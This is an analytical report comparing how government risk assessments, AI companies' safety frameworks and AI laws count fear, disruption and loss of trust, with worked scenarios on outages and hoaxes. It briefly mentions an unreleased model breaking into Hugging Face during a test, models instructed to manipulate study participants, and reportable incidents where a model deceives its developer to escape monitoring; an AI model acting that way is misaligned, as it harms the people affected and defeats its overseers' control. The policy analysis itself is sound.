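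The same approach can assign a dollar value to fear. If a typical victim would have lived another 40 years, or 14,600 days, $13.7 million comes to about $940 per day of life. At the weight of 0.05 suggested earlier, a day of fear counts as a loss of about $47, and a day of distress for three million people counts as a loss of about $140 million. The weight is a guess, but readers who disagree with it can substitute their own.

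The DHS assessments avoided putting a dollar value on deaths. *Armed Assault* gives two reasons: people judge the value of a life differently, and deaths already appear in their own category, so adding their value to the economic losses would count them twice. Willis and colleagues left that value out for the second reason. Neither is a reason against a single total in dollars, as long as each death is counted once. But readers who look only at the total won't see the judgement it contains about what a life is worth.

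Separate scores avoid this by leaving the weighing to whoever reads them. A minister with six scores for a flood and six for a cyberattack still has to decide which to spend money on, and may weigh the scores differently from one week to the next. Researchers therefore developed the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks, which lets panels do the weighing openly. Panel members read a summary of each risk in the same format, rank the risks alone, discuss their rankings and then rank the risks again.

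The method is meant to remove disagreements that arise because people define a risk differently or have the facts wrong, and to keep those that reflect different values. Willis and colleagues cite evaluations in which it did this fairly well. RAND used only the part of the method that defines and describes risks, and left DHS to set priorities. A panel seems well suited to judging fear, since its members can say how much they would give up to avoid a frightening night. They may still disagree at the end, and a different panel might rank the risks differently.

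### One outage under five methods

Suppose hackers cut the power to three million people for a day. During the outage, false text messages warn that the tap water is poisoned, and nearly everyone is afraid. Two people die, 40 suffer serious injuries and nobody has to leave home for as long as two days. The cost is 300 million in whichever currency the method uses.

For comparison, suppose an explosion at a factory kills 30 workers and seriously injures 200. It costs $40 million and interrupts no public services. The cause is obvious, so few people elsewhere are frightened. A severity threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in costs would exclude both the explosion and the outage. A threshold that also counted serious injuries, as California's does, would include the explosion but not the outage.

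The 2011 American index gives 5 × 2 + 40 = 50 distressed people for the outage, using the cyberattack factor of 1.0, and 5 × 30 + 200 = 350 for the explosion. Both results are "low", but the explosion scores seven times as much as the outage, and the index does not count the three million frightened people.

RAND's method rates the outage "medium" for lost services because it affects more than a million customers for less than a week. It rates the outage "medium to high" for loss of confidence. Two of the four statements used for that rating are true, because the outage is uncommon and people lack reliable information, and the statement about the government's response may also apply in some cases. The explosion is rated "low" for lost services and "none" for loss of confidence, but it causes far more deaths and injuries. The method does not rank the two events overall.

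**Britain.** The outage scores 1 for deaths, 2 for casualties and 3 for cost. Suppose officials combine the first two into a 2 for human welfare, and give the outage 3 for essential services, 3 for public behaviour and 0 for the rest. Its average over the seven dimensions is 11 ÷ 7 ≈ 1.6. The explosion scores 3 for human welfare, because of the 200 casualties, and 2 for cost, so its average is 5 ÷ 7 ≈ 0.7. The outage ranks higher on a simple average, but the two events would tie at 3 if officials used only each event's highest score.

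**The Netherlands.** The outage rates A for deaths, B for serious injuries and B for cost. Suppose analysts also give it A for lack of basic necessities, C for disruption of daily life and C for social and psychological impact:

1 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 9 + 9 = 26 points

The explosion gets B for deaths (3 points), C for injuries (9), A for cost (1) and perhaps A for psychological impact (1), a total of 14 points. Daily disruption and psychological impact account for 18 of the outage's 26 points, and deaths account for one.

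The outage costs $300 million, plus about $27 million for the deaths, $55 million for the injuries and $140 million for the fear, for a total of about $520 million. The explosion costs $40 million, plus $411 million for the deaths and $274 million for the injuries, for a total of $725 million.

| Method | Outage with hoaxes | Factory explosion | Ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| American index, 2011 | 50 people | 350 people | explosion |
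| RAND, confidence | medium to high | none | outage |
| RAND, lost services | medium | low | outage |
| British scores, simple average | 1.6 | 0.7 | outage |
| Dutch points, equal weights | 26 | 14 | outage |
| Dollars | $520 million | $725 million | explosion |

The rankings differ mainly because the methods treat fear differently. The American index infers fear from casualties and displacement, so it must rate the deadlier event as more distressing unless the other event displaces many people. The British and Dutch methods score fear and disruption separately and count those scores as much as the scores for deaths. In the dollar total, the ranking depends on the weight given to a day of fear. The two events would be equal at a weight of about 0.12, which means that each person would give up three hours of life to avoid a day of fear.

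The outage's lead under the Dutch method is fragile because it depends on two ratings that analysts choose largely by judgement. If they had given the outage B for daily disruption and A for psychological impact, its total would have been 12 and the explosion would have ranked higher. The British result could also change a great deal. If one in 5,000 of the frightened people developed a psychological illness that needed treatment, there would be 600 more casualties and the casualty score would rise from 2 to 4.

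### Criticisms and replies

The National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, reviewed DHS's risk analysis in 2010, a year before the first national assessment. It found DHS's methods adequate for natural disasters but not for terrorism, and concluded that no single meaningful indicator could combine the two. DHS followed that advice in part. It kept the categories of harm separate and claimed to identify only large differences, but it still compared terrorist attacks with natural hazards, which the Council had doubted it could usefully do.

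The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that DHS had not documented its 2014 review of homeland security well enough for others to check or repeat the analysis. RAND designed its method partly in response, with fixed scales and written reasons for each rating. But DHS restricts the sheets that contain the ratings to official use, so outsiders can check the rules but not how analysts applied them. Willis and colleagues also concede that another group following the same steps might reach different decisions.

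In Europe, the psychologist Charles Vlek questioned in 2013 whether analysts could rate such different scenarios reliably enough to compare them. The Dutch recalculate their results with other weights, but this doesn't address his doubt because the ratings stay the same. Asking several groups to rate the same scenario independently would show how much the ratings vary.

The Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed the British method and wanted more attention to how one failure leads to others. The register now covers this to some extent. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026) rates a national power outage as unlikely but catastrophic, because it could quickly bring down water, communications and transport. It also says the new edition draws on the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal.

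The National Research Council had also urged DHS to fund research on the social effects of disasters and attacks, and to use the results when it estimated harm. DHS paid for such research, and in 2011 it expected new findings within five years. Four years later, the draft sheet on attacks against the power grid still listed all three entries for psychological distress as "to be determined".

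## What AI companies' thresholds and tests count

DHS reserved an entry for psychological distress, though it was sometimes left blank. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have no such entry in the documents they use to decide which models need extra safeguards. Their definitions of the worst harms may still cover some disruption and loss of trust, depending on the exact wording.

The companies revise these documents often. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect in July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026 because most of the document dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building. The possibility that Astra had reached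 the Critical level for cybersecurity prompted the decision, as did a test in which another unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI was still working on a framework for safety cases at the end of September, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Safety cases are structured arguments, backed by evidence, about how risky a system is. OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed no new Preparedness Framework among its posts from early October to 9 November, so the 2025 version seems to have remained the company's main statement of which harms it tracks. The two events behind the rewrite concerned what models could do and how well OpenAI controlled them, which gives little reason to expect a new definition of severe harm.

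### OpenAI's high bar and its lower one

In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI counts a harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injury, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that "the most severe risks receive attention commensurate with their magnitude", and that its other safeguards address many lesser harms. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, the attacks of 11 September meet the threshold. Most of the other events described so far fall far below it. The CrowdStrike failure cost the largest American companies about $5.4 billion, less than 3 per cent of $200 billion, and the anthrax letters killed five people.

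OpenAI does not say whether a mental illness can be a "grave injury", though the ordinary meaning of the words suggests that only physical injuries count. On that reading, no amount of psychological illness would count towards the threshold. If lasting PTSD did count, the 91,000 New Yorkers who probably had it six months after September 11 would have been enough to meet the threshold many times over, even without the deaths.

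The lower threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion appears in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published in May to show how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The older framework remains the foundation of OpenAI's approach. The new threshold is about 40 times lower for deaths and 200 times lower for money. The dirty bomb in the Los Angeles study, with 180 deaths and nearly $16 billion in losses, would meet the new threshold but not the old one.

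OpenAI's capability thresholds hardly changed, even though a lower bar should bring in more threats. The new framework sorts models into three tiers for each of three risks: weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. For biological and chemical weapons, Tier 2 repeats the wording of the older High threshold, and Tier 3 repeats the wording of Critical. The upper cyber tiers match the older thresholds almost as closely. A model therefore reaches the upper tiers at the same level of ability whether the feared attack would kill 50 people or 5,000.

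This makes some sense, because help with making a known chemical weapon is much the same however many people the weapon kills. But a weaker model might be enough for a smaller attack. To protect people from smaller attacks, a company has to look for the abilities those attacks require, as well as lower the number of deaths in its definition.

OpenAI's newer definition also covers more than deaths and financial losses. It includes risks of severe harm "including" those above the threshold, and one of its four categories of systemic risk is harmful manipulation, the category closest to loss of trust. Examples are influence operations, election interference and campaigns to undermine democratic processes. OpenAI estimates severity and probability for the other three categories but not yet for manipulation, where it describes its approach as exploratory and sets no tiers.

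### Three harms and five criteria

OpenAI uses five criteria to decide which abilities belong in a Tracked Category, meaning that it tests models for them before release and requires safeguards above a threshold:

- Plausible: there is a causal path by which frontier AI could enable severe harm.
- Measurable: evaluators have, or could build, tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: a plausible threat model would lead to severe harm.
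- Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker using the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the severe harm at once, or no feasible measure could put it right.

An ability has to meet all five criteria. Every criterion except "net new" mentions severe harm, so an event below that threshold automatically fails four of them. Changing "severe harm" to "harm" in all but the third criterion makes them more informative about smaller events. Three invented cases show the result.

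In the first case, someone leaves a weak radioactive source in a shopping centre and spreads false reports that a whole city is contaminated. As in Goiânia, few people die and about 100,000 ask for screening. A model could plausibly help with the false reports. An evaluator could measure how convincing they are, but not how many people would ask for screening because of them. People queued for screening in Goiânia in 1987 without an attacker or AI, so the outcome is hardly new. People would feel the fear at once. But even the Los Angeles bomb, at an estimated cost of nearly $16 billion, would reach only 8 per cent of $200 billion.

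The second case is an attack that cuts off a region's electricity. Evaluators already test the relevant hacking skills, and people feel an outage immediately. Hackers cut the power in Ukraine in 2015, so the outcome itself is not new. But OpenAI's wording takes account of the attacker and the cost, so the attack would count as new if a lone criminal could carry it out for a few thousand dollars.

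An attack on a national grid could be severe by OpenAI's definition, but a day without power in one region would not be. At the British value of lost load, the Iberian blackout cost about €4 billion, or roughly $4.5 billion, in eight hours. At that rate, the power would have to stay off for about two weeks to cost $200 billion. Deaths might reach OpenAI's threshold sooner. New York's 2003 blackout caused about 90 excess deaths in a city of eight million. At the same rate, a blackout affecting 60 million people would cause about 675 deaths, and three such blackouts in a row would cause just over 2,000. A long outage would probably become more dangerous each day as water and fuel ran out.

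The third case is a wave of hoaxes in which one person releases 200 false alarms in a month, including pictures of broken bridges, forged warnings about tap water and cloned voices of officials. A model could plausibly produce most of this material, and evaluators could test how often people believe it. In 2021, few people working alone could have made so many convincing hoaxes so cheaply. If a false alarm stops trains, the harm is immediate. Loss of trust builds up slowly, so it counts only if it can't be repaired, and the experiments on trust don't clearly show whether it can.

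The recorded costs of hoaxes are far below OpenAI's threshold for "economic damage". A false message from the Associated Press's account in 2013 cut the value of American shares by $130 billion, but prices recovered within minutes, so the fall did little economic damage.

| Criterion | Radiological scare | Regional outage | Wave of hoaxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | yes | yes | yes |
| Measurable | partly | yes | partly |
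| Severe | no | only if very large and long | no |
| Net new | hardly | yes, for a weaker attacker | yes, at this volume |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | yes | yes | disruption yes, trust loss unclear |

OpenAI's safeguards against the worst cyberattacks also hinder attacks on a single town, because both require the same abilities. But no deadlier threat in a Tracked Category requires the same abilities as the hoaxes.

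### Why radiological threats and persuasion rank low

OpenAI puts nuclear and radiological weapons in a Research Category, meaning that it studies the risks without setting High or Critical thresholds. It explains that much of the necessary information about nuclear weapons is classified and that fissile material is very hard to get. It gives nuclear risks priority over radiological ones because it expects them to be much more severe, and it puts biological tests ahead of chemical ones for the same reason.

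In explaining its priorities, OpenAI mentions only severity, but expected harm also depends on probability. Suppose that each year terrorists have a one in 100,000 chance of setting off a nuclear weapon that would kill 100,000 people, and a one in 100 chance of setting off a dirty bomb that would kill 180. The expected toll is one death a year from the nuclear weapon and 1.8 from the dirty bomb, so the less severe weapon is the greater risk. These probabilities are invented, and different ones could reverse the order.

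The ranking may make little practical difference. Attackers need radioactive material for either weapon, and a chatbot cannot supply it. OpenAI also builds in safeguards so that its models refuse high-risk questions about making weapons. The definition of the radiological risk leaves a larger gap. It covers a model enabling someone to create a radiological threat, which may not include someone who only spreads a false story about contamination.

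OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk in the first version of its framework, from 2023. It removed persuasion in 2025 because it did not fit the new criteria, including the definition of severe harm. OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need solutions across society. It mentioned its rules against using its products to manipulate political views, its investigations of influence operations, and its support for technical standards that show where a picture or recording came from.

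The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, finds this unconvincing. He accepts that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion but says OpenAI should still track the risk. He points out that the old Critical threshold described a model that could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Such a model could plausibly cause severe harm by any definition, for instance by persuading people to ignore a real evacuation order.

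The case for a threshold depends largely on whether testing the model would reveal anything useful. A persuasiveness score would not predict the liar's dividend, for instance, and the spread of a forgery also depends on social media companies and on who shares it. But a sudden rise in a model's persuasiveness would be a reason to strengthen those social defences, and nobody would notice the rise without measuring it. OpenAI's argument is therefore a better reason for not relying on tests alone than for having no threshold.

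### Anthropic's definition without numbers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers "catastrophic risk", a term for the worst harms advanced AI could do. Its examples are threats to humanity's existence and "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic uses the term in its plain meaning and does not define it by a number of deaths or dollars. It uses separate documents to address the definitions in particular laws.

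The second half of this definition could include a disaster that kills few people directly. For example, trade might stop if banks around the world could no longer tell genuine payments from forged ones. But the word "global" excludes most of the events described so far, such as the Iberian blackout and a water scare in one city, because they did not destabilise a global system.

The policy's thresholds are narrower than its definition. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that might sabotage the work people rely on them for, and one concerns AI that automates research. None is specifically about cyberattacks or manipulation, and there is no threshold for attacks on payment systems, although a reader would expect one from the definition. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover at least these four threats and can add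 others, so the gap may not be permanent.

Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons covers weapons that could have consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19". The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic led to nearly 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. The pandemic also closed schools and businesses in most of the world. Anthropic does not restrict the comparison to deaths, so an assessor could include disruption and distress. This would rarely change the result, because a weapon that disrupted life as much as COVID-19 did would almost certainly kill very many people too.

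The description for known weapons, "serious potential for catastrophic damages", is less demanding. Anthropic's safeguards for them include classifiers, programs that look for dangerous requests and block the answers. A classifier works from the request, which doesn't show how many people the user would eventually hurt, so it should also stop some people who would have released a small amount of a chemical to close a railway station. It would not stop someone who only wanted to announce that the chemical was there.

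### Google DeepMind's two levels

Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels are the minimum abilities that a model would need to cause severe harm. In version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company added Tracked Capability Levels for significant risks that may appear when a model is less capable. When a model reaches either level, the company must assess the risk that remains after safeguards. At a critical level, it also requires a safety case.

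Google DeepMind's lower tier is the closest any of these frameworks comes to a threshold for less deadly misuse. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it applies when a model creates a material risk of attacks by people with low to medium resources that could cause "significant but not severe harm". Depending on how Google DeepMind applies these words, the tier could cover something like the anthrax letters or a dirty bomb. The descriptions of the levels don't define "significant" or "severe" by a number of deaths or dollars, so outsiders can't easily check where the line between them is.

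Cyberattacks and manipulation have no lower tier. The only other tracked level is for AI systems that might evade human control. Google DeepMind may add more tracked levels as it develops its threat models. For now, an attack that stopped a city's trains for a day might not be covered by any level, because the harm would be significant and there is no cyber level for significant harm.

The companies' choices of capability thresholds differ most for the kinds of misuse that are likely to frighten or disrupt more than they kill:

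| Kind of misuse | OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High and Critical | known and novel weapons | tracked and critical |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | research only | none | tracked and critical |
| Cyberattacks | High and Critical | none | critical only |
| Manipulation | none | none | critical only, exploratory |

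Google DeepMind's critical levels for misuse depend on "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm usually means an average over all attempts, so the harm from many small attacks could add up to a severe total. If a model led to 500 extra attacks a year that each cost $20 million, the expected harm would be $10 billion a year, even though no single attack reached $1 billion. Google DeepMind does not say whether it adds up harm this way. If it does, its framework would cover repeated attacks that a limit on single incidents misses.

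Google DeepMind is the only one of the three with a capability level for manipulation, which it calls exploratory. A model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations "over the course of interactions with the model". That phrase makes the level much narrower, because a parent who receives a forged text message about poisoned water has not interacted with the model that wrote it. A model that writes one convincing lie for a million readers apparently would not count, although a chatbot that talks a thousand people out of evacuating would if the harm was severe.

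Google DeepMind recommends only moderate security against theft for such a model, because it expects the harm to develop slowly and society to have defences. That is reasonable for a long campaign to change political opinions, but a hoax can do its damage in an hour, before any defence can work.

### What the tests measure

The tests for biological weapons measure knowledge and skill. OpenAI examines whether a model can provide sensitive information for each stage of making such a weapon, including help with laboratory problems, and whether it can use relevant tools. OpenAI begins with automated tests and chooses in advance, for each one, a score that would suggest the model may have reached a threshold. Slower and more expensive studies can follow, such as laboratory experiments with volunteers or attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model.

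In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site and its partners ran a laboratory trial in which 153 novices attempted a set of harmless biology tasks. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the other half only the internet. About 5 per cent of those with AI and 7 per cent of those without it completed the core tasks, so the trial found no significant uplift. Those models are now well out of date, but a trial with current models would still measure the percentage of people who completed the tasks, not how many people an attack would kill or frighten.

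Cyber evaluations often use a kind of puzzle called capture the flag. Evaluators hide a piece of text in a computer system, and the model succeeds if it breaks in and finds the text. In harder tests, evaluators simulate a whole network and count how many steps of an attack the model completes. The UK's AI Security Institute has included a simulated industrial control system among its tests. It scored that test by the number of steps completed too, so the score did not measure how many homes would have lost a service.

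OpenAI's finding on Astra followed the same logic. The Critical threshold for cybersecurity refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels", where "severity" means how serious the software flaw is, not how much people suffer. A model can also reach the threshold by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) says the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent.

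After further tests, OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra did meet the threshold. The threshold does not require an estimate of how many hospitals an attack would close or for how long, so two models could both meet it even if one could cause far more disruption than the other.

An evaluator could score disruption using the customer-hours that electricity companies already record. Suppose a simulated utility serves 200,000 customers. In a test, the model cuts off 40,000 of them and the operators need six hours to restore the supply:

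40,000 customers × 6 hours = 240,000 customer-hours

The second number depends on the operators as much as on the model, so the evaluator would need to repeat the test with quick and slow repairs. The result would be an estimate for one imaginary utility, but it would still be more informative about disruption than the number of steps the model completed.

Fear would be harder to score, because no ethics committee would allow researchers to convince thousands of parents that their water was poisoned. But they can show volunteers a clearly fictional report and measure their anxiety, as Canetti and her colleagues did with cyberattacks. An AI company could use this method to compare the anxiety caused by reports written by a model with that caused by reports written by people. None of the evaluations described in the three companies' frameworks does this.

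### An experiment on manipulation

The closest thing to such a test is a Google DeepMind study from March 2026. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Some participants discussed public policy, money or health with an AI model that the researchers had explicitly told to use manipulative tactics. Others discussed the same topics with a model that the researchers had given a position to promote but had not told to manipulate. A comparison group read information on cards instead.

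The researchers measured how often the model used manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear. They separately measured whether participants changed their beliefs or behaviour, for example how they invested in a simulated market or which dietary supplements they preferred. The model used these tactics more often when instructed to, and it could change both beliefs and behaviour. Results varied between countries and topics, and the model was least effective on health.

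More manipulation did not reliably lead to more success. The cheapest way for companies to test a model for manipulation is to have a program count suspicious sentences in its conversations, but that count might be a poor guide to how many minds the model changes.

The study shows that companies can measure some of a model's effects on people, not only its abilities. However, it measured whether participants changed their minds during the experiment, not whether they trusted doctors or officials less afterwards. It treated fear as a tactic rather than a harm, so an attempt that badly frightened a participant but didn't change her investments counted as a failure. Because participants talked with the model, the results are weak evidence about people who only see a forged picture or message.

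### Safeguards below the bar

Companies may still address harms that fall below their thresholds. Each company has rules for users and ways to enforce them, and these rules can forbid a harmful use however few people it would kill. Anthropic leaves harms short of catastrophe to its Usage Policy and its research on how AI affects society. Google DeepMind describes its framework as one part of a wider set of safety practices.

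Companies enforce their rules partly by watching for misuse and closing accounts. OpenAI reported in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that promoted a supposed research institute in Israel. The people behind it had copied academic work, hidden their Russian origins and published an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. The campaign apparently reached few people.

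Threat reports like this one measure how far a deception spreads, which the capability thresholds leave out. In 2024 OpenAI began grading influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which the researcher Ben Nimmo had designed before he joined the company. Its six categories range from campaigns that stay within one community on one platform to campaigns that lead to a policy response or other concrete action, or that include a call for violence. If OpenAI applied the scale to hoaxes, the false picture of the Lancaster bridge might reach the top category, because it stopped trains. However, the scale applies to operations that have already happened and does not measure how many people they frightened.

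OpenAI also reports some users to the police. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes the company's policy. Trained staff review conversations that automated systems have flagged and notify the authorities if they see an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, even if the user has not named a target, a method and a time. In one case OpenAI told the FBI about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers, and the FBI passed the information to Brazil. The farmer's lawyer denies that he is guilty.

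The total of more than 200 referrals between July and September is hard to interpret. Rijo points out that OpenAI gave no figures for earlier quarters, conversations examined, or arrests and charges. The total could reflect effective monitoring, more users planning violence, or staff becoming quicker to call the police. The policy concerns harm to others, so it is also unclear whether staff would refer someone who wanted help with a false bomb threat but intended to hurt nobody.

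On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced further limits. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), ChatGPT will give every user less detail about past mass attacks and will not reconstruct how an attacker carried one out. It will be able to end a conversation if someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Teenagers will get less practical information about weapons and security systems. These limits apply to violence of any size, including attacks far below the bar for severe harm. But because they concern violence, they do little about an outage or a forged warning.

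Most of these safeguards work only on a company's own services. OpenAI can close a ChatGPT account, but no one can monitor a person who runs a freely downloadable model at home. Such a model may well be good enough to forge the pictures and messages in the wave of hoaxes. Monitoring accounts therefore works better against attacks that require the most capable models than against hoaxes that almost any recent model could produce.

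In the same October announcement, OpenAI promised a Community Safety Report on preventing violence and "other community safety issues". The first edition is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026, with another every six months. Rijo reports that the editions will include anonymised examples, policy changes and data on how well the safeguards work. OpenAI has not listed the figures it will publish. To show how well it deals with harms below the threshold, OpenAI would need to count hoaxes, threats and attacks on services separately from planned killings, and estimate how many people each incident affected.

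## What AI laws count

OpenAI can choose what its Community Safety Report counts, but legislators decide which risks the company must assess and which incidents it must report. By December 2026, California and the European Union had such laws in force, and New York's was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The two American laws set a minimum number of casualties or dollars in damage. The European rules set no minimum and explicitly mention disruption and mental health.

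### California's definition

California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) explains that the act sets no specific safety standards. Developers only have to explain whether and how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, so the definition of that term determines which risks they have to cover.

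AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of the act. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property". The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
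- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The act does not define "serious injury". Elsewhere it uses the narrower phrases "bodily injury" and "serious physical injury", and courts often presume that legislators who choose different words mean different things. A lawyer could therefore argue that "serious injury" includes mental illness, in which case 51 people with severe PTSD would meet the threshold. But the drafters may have been inconsistent. The committee's summary gives the threshold as "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage" and leaves out injuries.

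### Whether lost trade is lost property

Under the act, property can be "tangible or intangible". A burnt-out transformer is tangible property, and money stolen from a bank account is presumably intangible property. But a restaurant that closes for three days because it has no electricity loses income that it expected but did not yet have. Lawyers usually call this economic loss and distinguish it from damage to property.

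Two provisions favour a broader reading. One requires courts to interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes. The other states that a fall in the value of equity, such as company shares, does not count as property damage. That exclusion would be unnecessary if only broken equipment counted, though legislators may have added it just to remove doubt. The narrower reading seems more natural, because people can lose or damage only what they already have.

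The choice of reading matters most for outages. The 2025 cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover cost an estimated £1.9 billion, but most of that was presumably lost business, so on the narrow reading a similar attack might fall well short of $1 billion. The equity exclusion rules out paper losses like the brief fall in American shares after the false Associated Press message of 2013. The exclusion doesn't mention digital currencies, although a Bitcoin owner whose coins fall in price still has the same coins.

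### Attacks that a person supervises

The condition on human oversight has a larger effect than the dollar figure. Suppose criminals black out a city by directing a model step by step as it breaks into a power company. The model is not helping with one of the listed weapons, and it is acting under human oversight and doing what its users want. A lawyer might argue that a model has evaded its developer's control if its users have tricked it into ignoring its safeguards, but "evading" more naturally describes something a model does by itself. On the plain wording, then, this attack would fall outside the definition even if it killed 100 people.

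Legislators may have wanted to separate what is new about AI from ordinary computer crime, but they did not make that distinction for weapons, where a model's help counts even if a person directs every step.

The word "meaningful" is open to interpretation. If a hacker tells a model to black out a city and then leaves it to work alone, nobody oversees the attack, even though a person wanted it. More attacks will meet the condition as models need less direction, and OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity already describes a model that needs only a general goal. But if the hacker checked on the model every hour and corrected its mistakes, the law might not cover the attack, even if it did the same damage.

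Hoaxes are even less likely to count. A person who uses a model to forge a warning about poisoned water is supervising it. Even if the model sent the warning unprompted, the act would not be murder, assault, extortion or theft unless the message demanded money, no matter how many people it frightened.

### Repeated attacks and public information

The act does not define "incident", so it is unclear when several attacks count as one. Unconnected attacks presumably count separately, whatever they cost in total. But if one model does $20 million of damage to each of 100 utilities on the same night through the same software flaw, a lawyer could reasonably call that a single incident, and the $2 billion total would be well over the act's threshold. The intrusion that disabled controllers at more than 30 Minnesota water systems in July 2026 falls between these cases, because it was coordinated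 but each town had to deal with its own failure.

The act also excludes risks from information that a model provides if people can get it in "a substantially similar form" from a source other than another AI model of this kind. If a chatbot repeats what is in a library book, the risk does not count, however severe it is. This probably excludes more risks from crude attacks than from sophisticated ones, since information about crude methods is easier to find. A crude attack may be enough for someone who mainly wants an audience. However, the exclusion does not cover actions that a model takes itself, and a book can't answer a reader's questions about what went wrong, as a model can. According to the committee, legislators added this exclusion and the one for equity while narrowing the bill to meet opponents' concerns.

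The act provides for a yearly review of the definitions that determine which models and developers it covers, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The review does not include the definition of catastrophic risk, so the state is not scheduled to reconsider which harms count.

### New York's version

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The earlier version dealt with "critical harm", which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) summarises as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damages.

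Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk, so the same doubts about lost trade, supervised attacks and single incidents apply there. The main relevant difference is the deadline for reporting an incident, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. California's deadline falls to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Illinois has passed a similar law, which has a 72-hour deadline and is also due to take effect at the start of 2027.

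Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that all three states define a reportable "critical safety incident" identically. It can be any of four things:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
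- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

An injury to even one person counts if the developer has lost control of the model. If someone misuses a model that is working normally, the harm counts only if it meets the full definition of catastrophic risk.

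Arnold and Llerena consider this bar far too high for such a light duty. California's reporting form needs little more than a date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies. They also argue that if a law covers only mass deaths or enormous damage, governments will learn from the reports only what they would already know. Outages are a partial exception, because everyone in a blacked-out city knows that the power has failed, but perhaps only the developer can see that its model helped the attackers. A report would therefore be useful even after an obvious disaster, which strengthens the case for also requiring one after smaller disruptions.

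### Systemic risk in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", meaning a risk that is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from a model's wide reach or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole", and it must be able to spread at scale. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial loss, so an event could qualify through disruption or fear alone.

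The requirement that the risk be specific to advanced abilities could exclude many hoaxes. If a small model that anyone can run at home could forge a picture of a broken bridge just as well, the risk is hardly specific to the most advanced models. A hoax that required thousands of different messages, each convincing to its recipient, would be more likely to qualify.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how developers can meet these duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that signing is voluntary. Developers who sign must always assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

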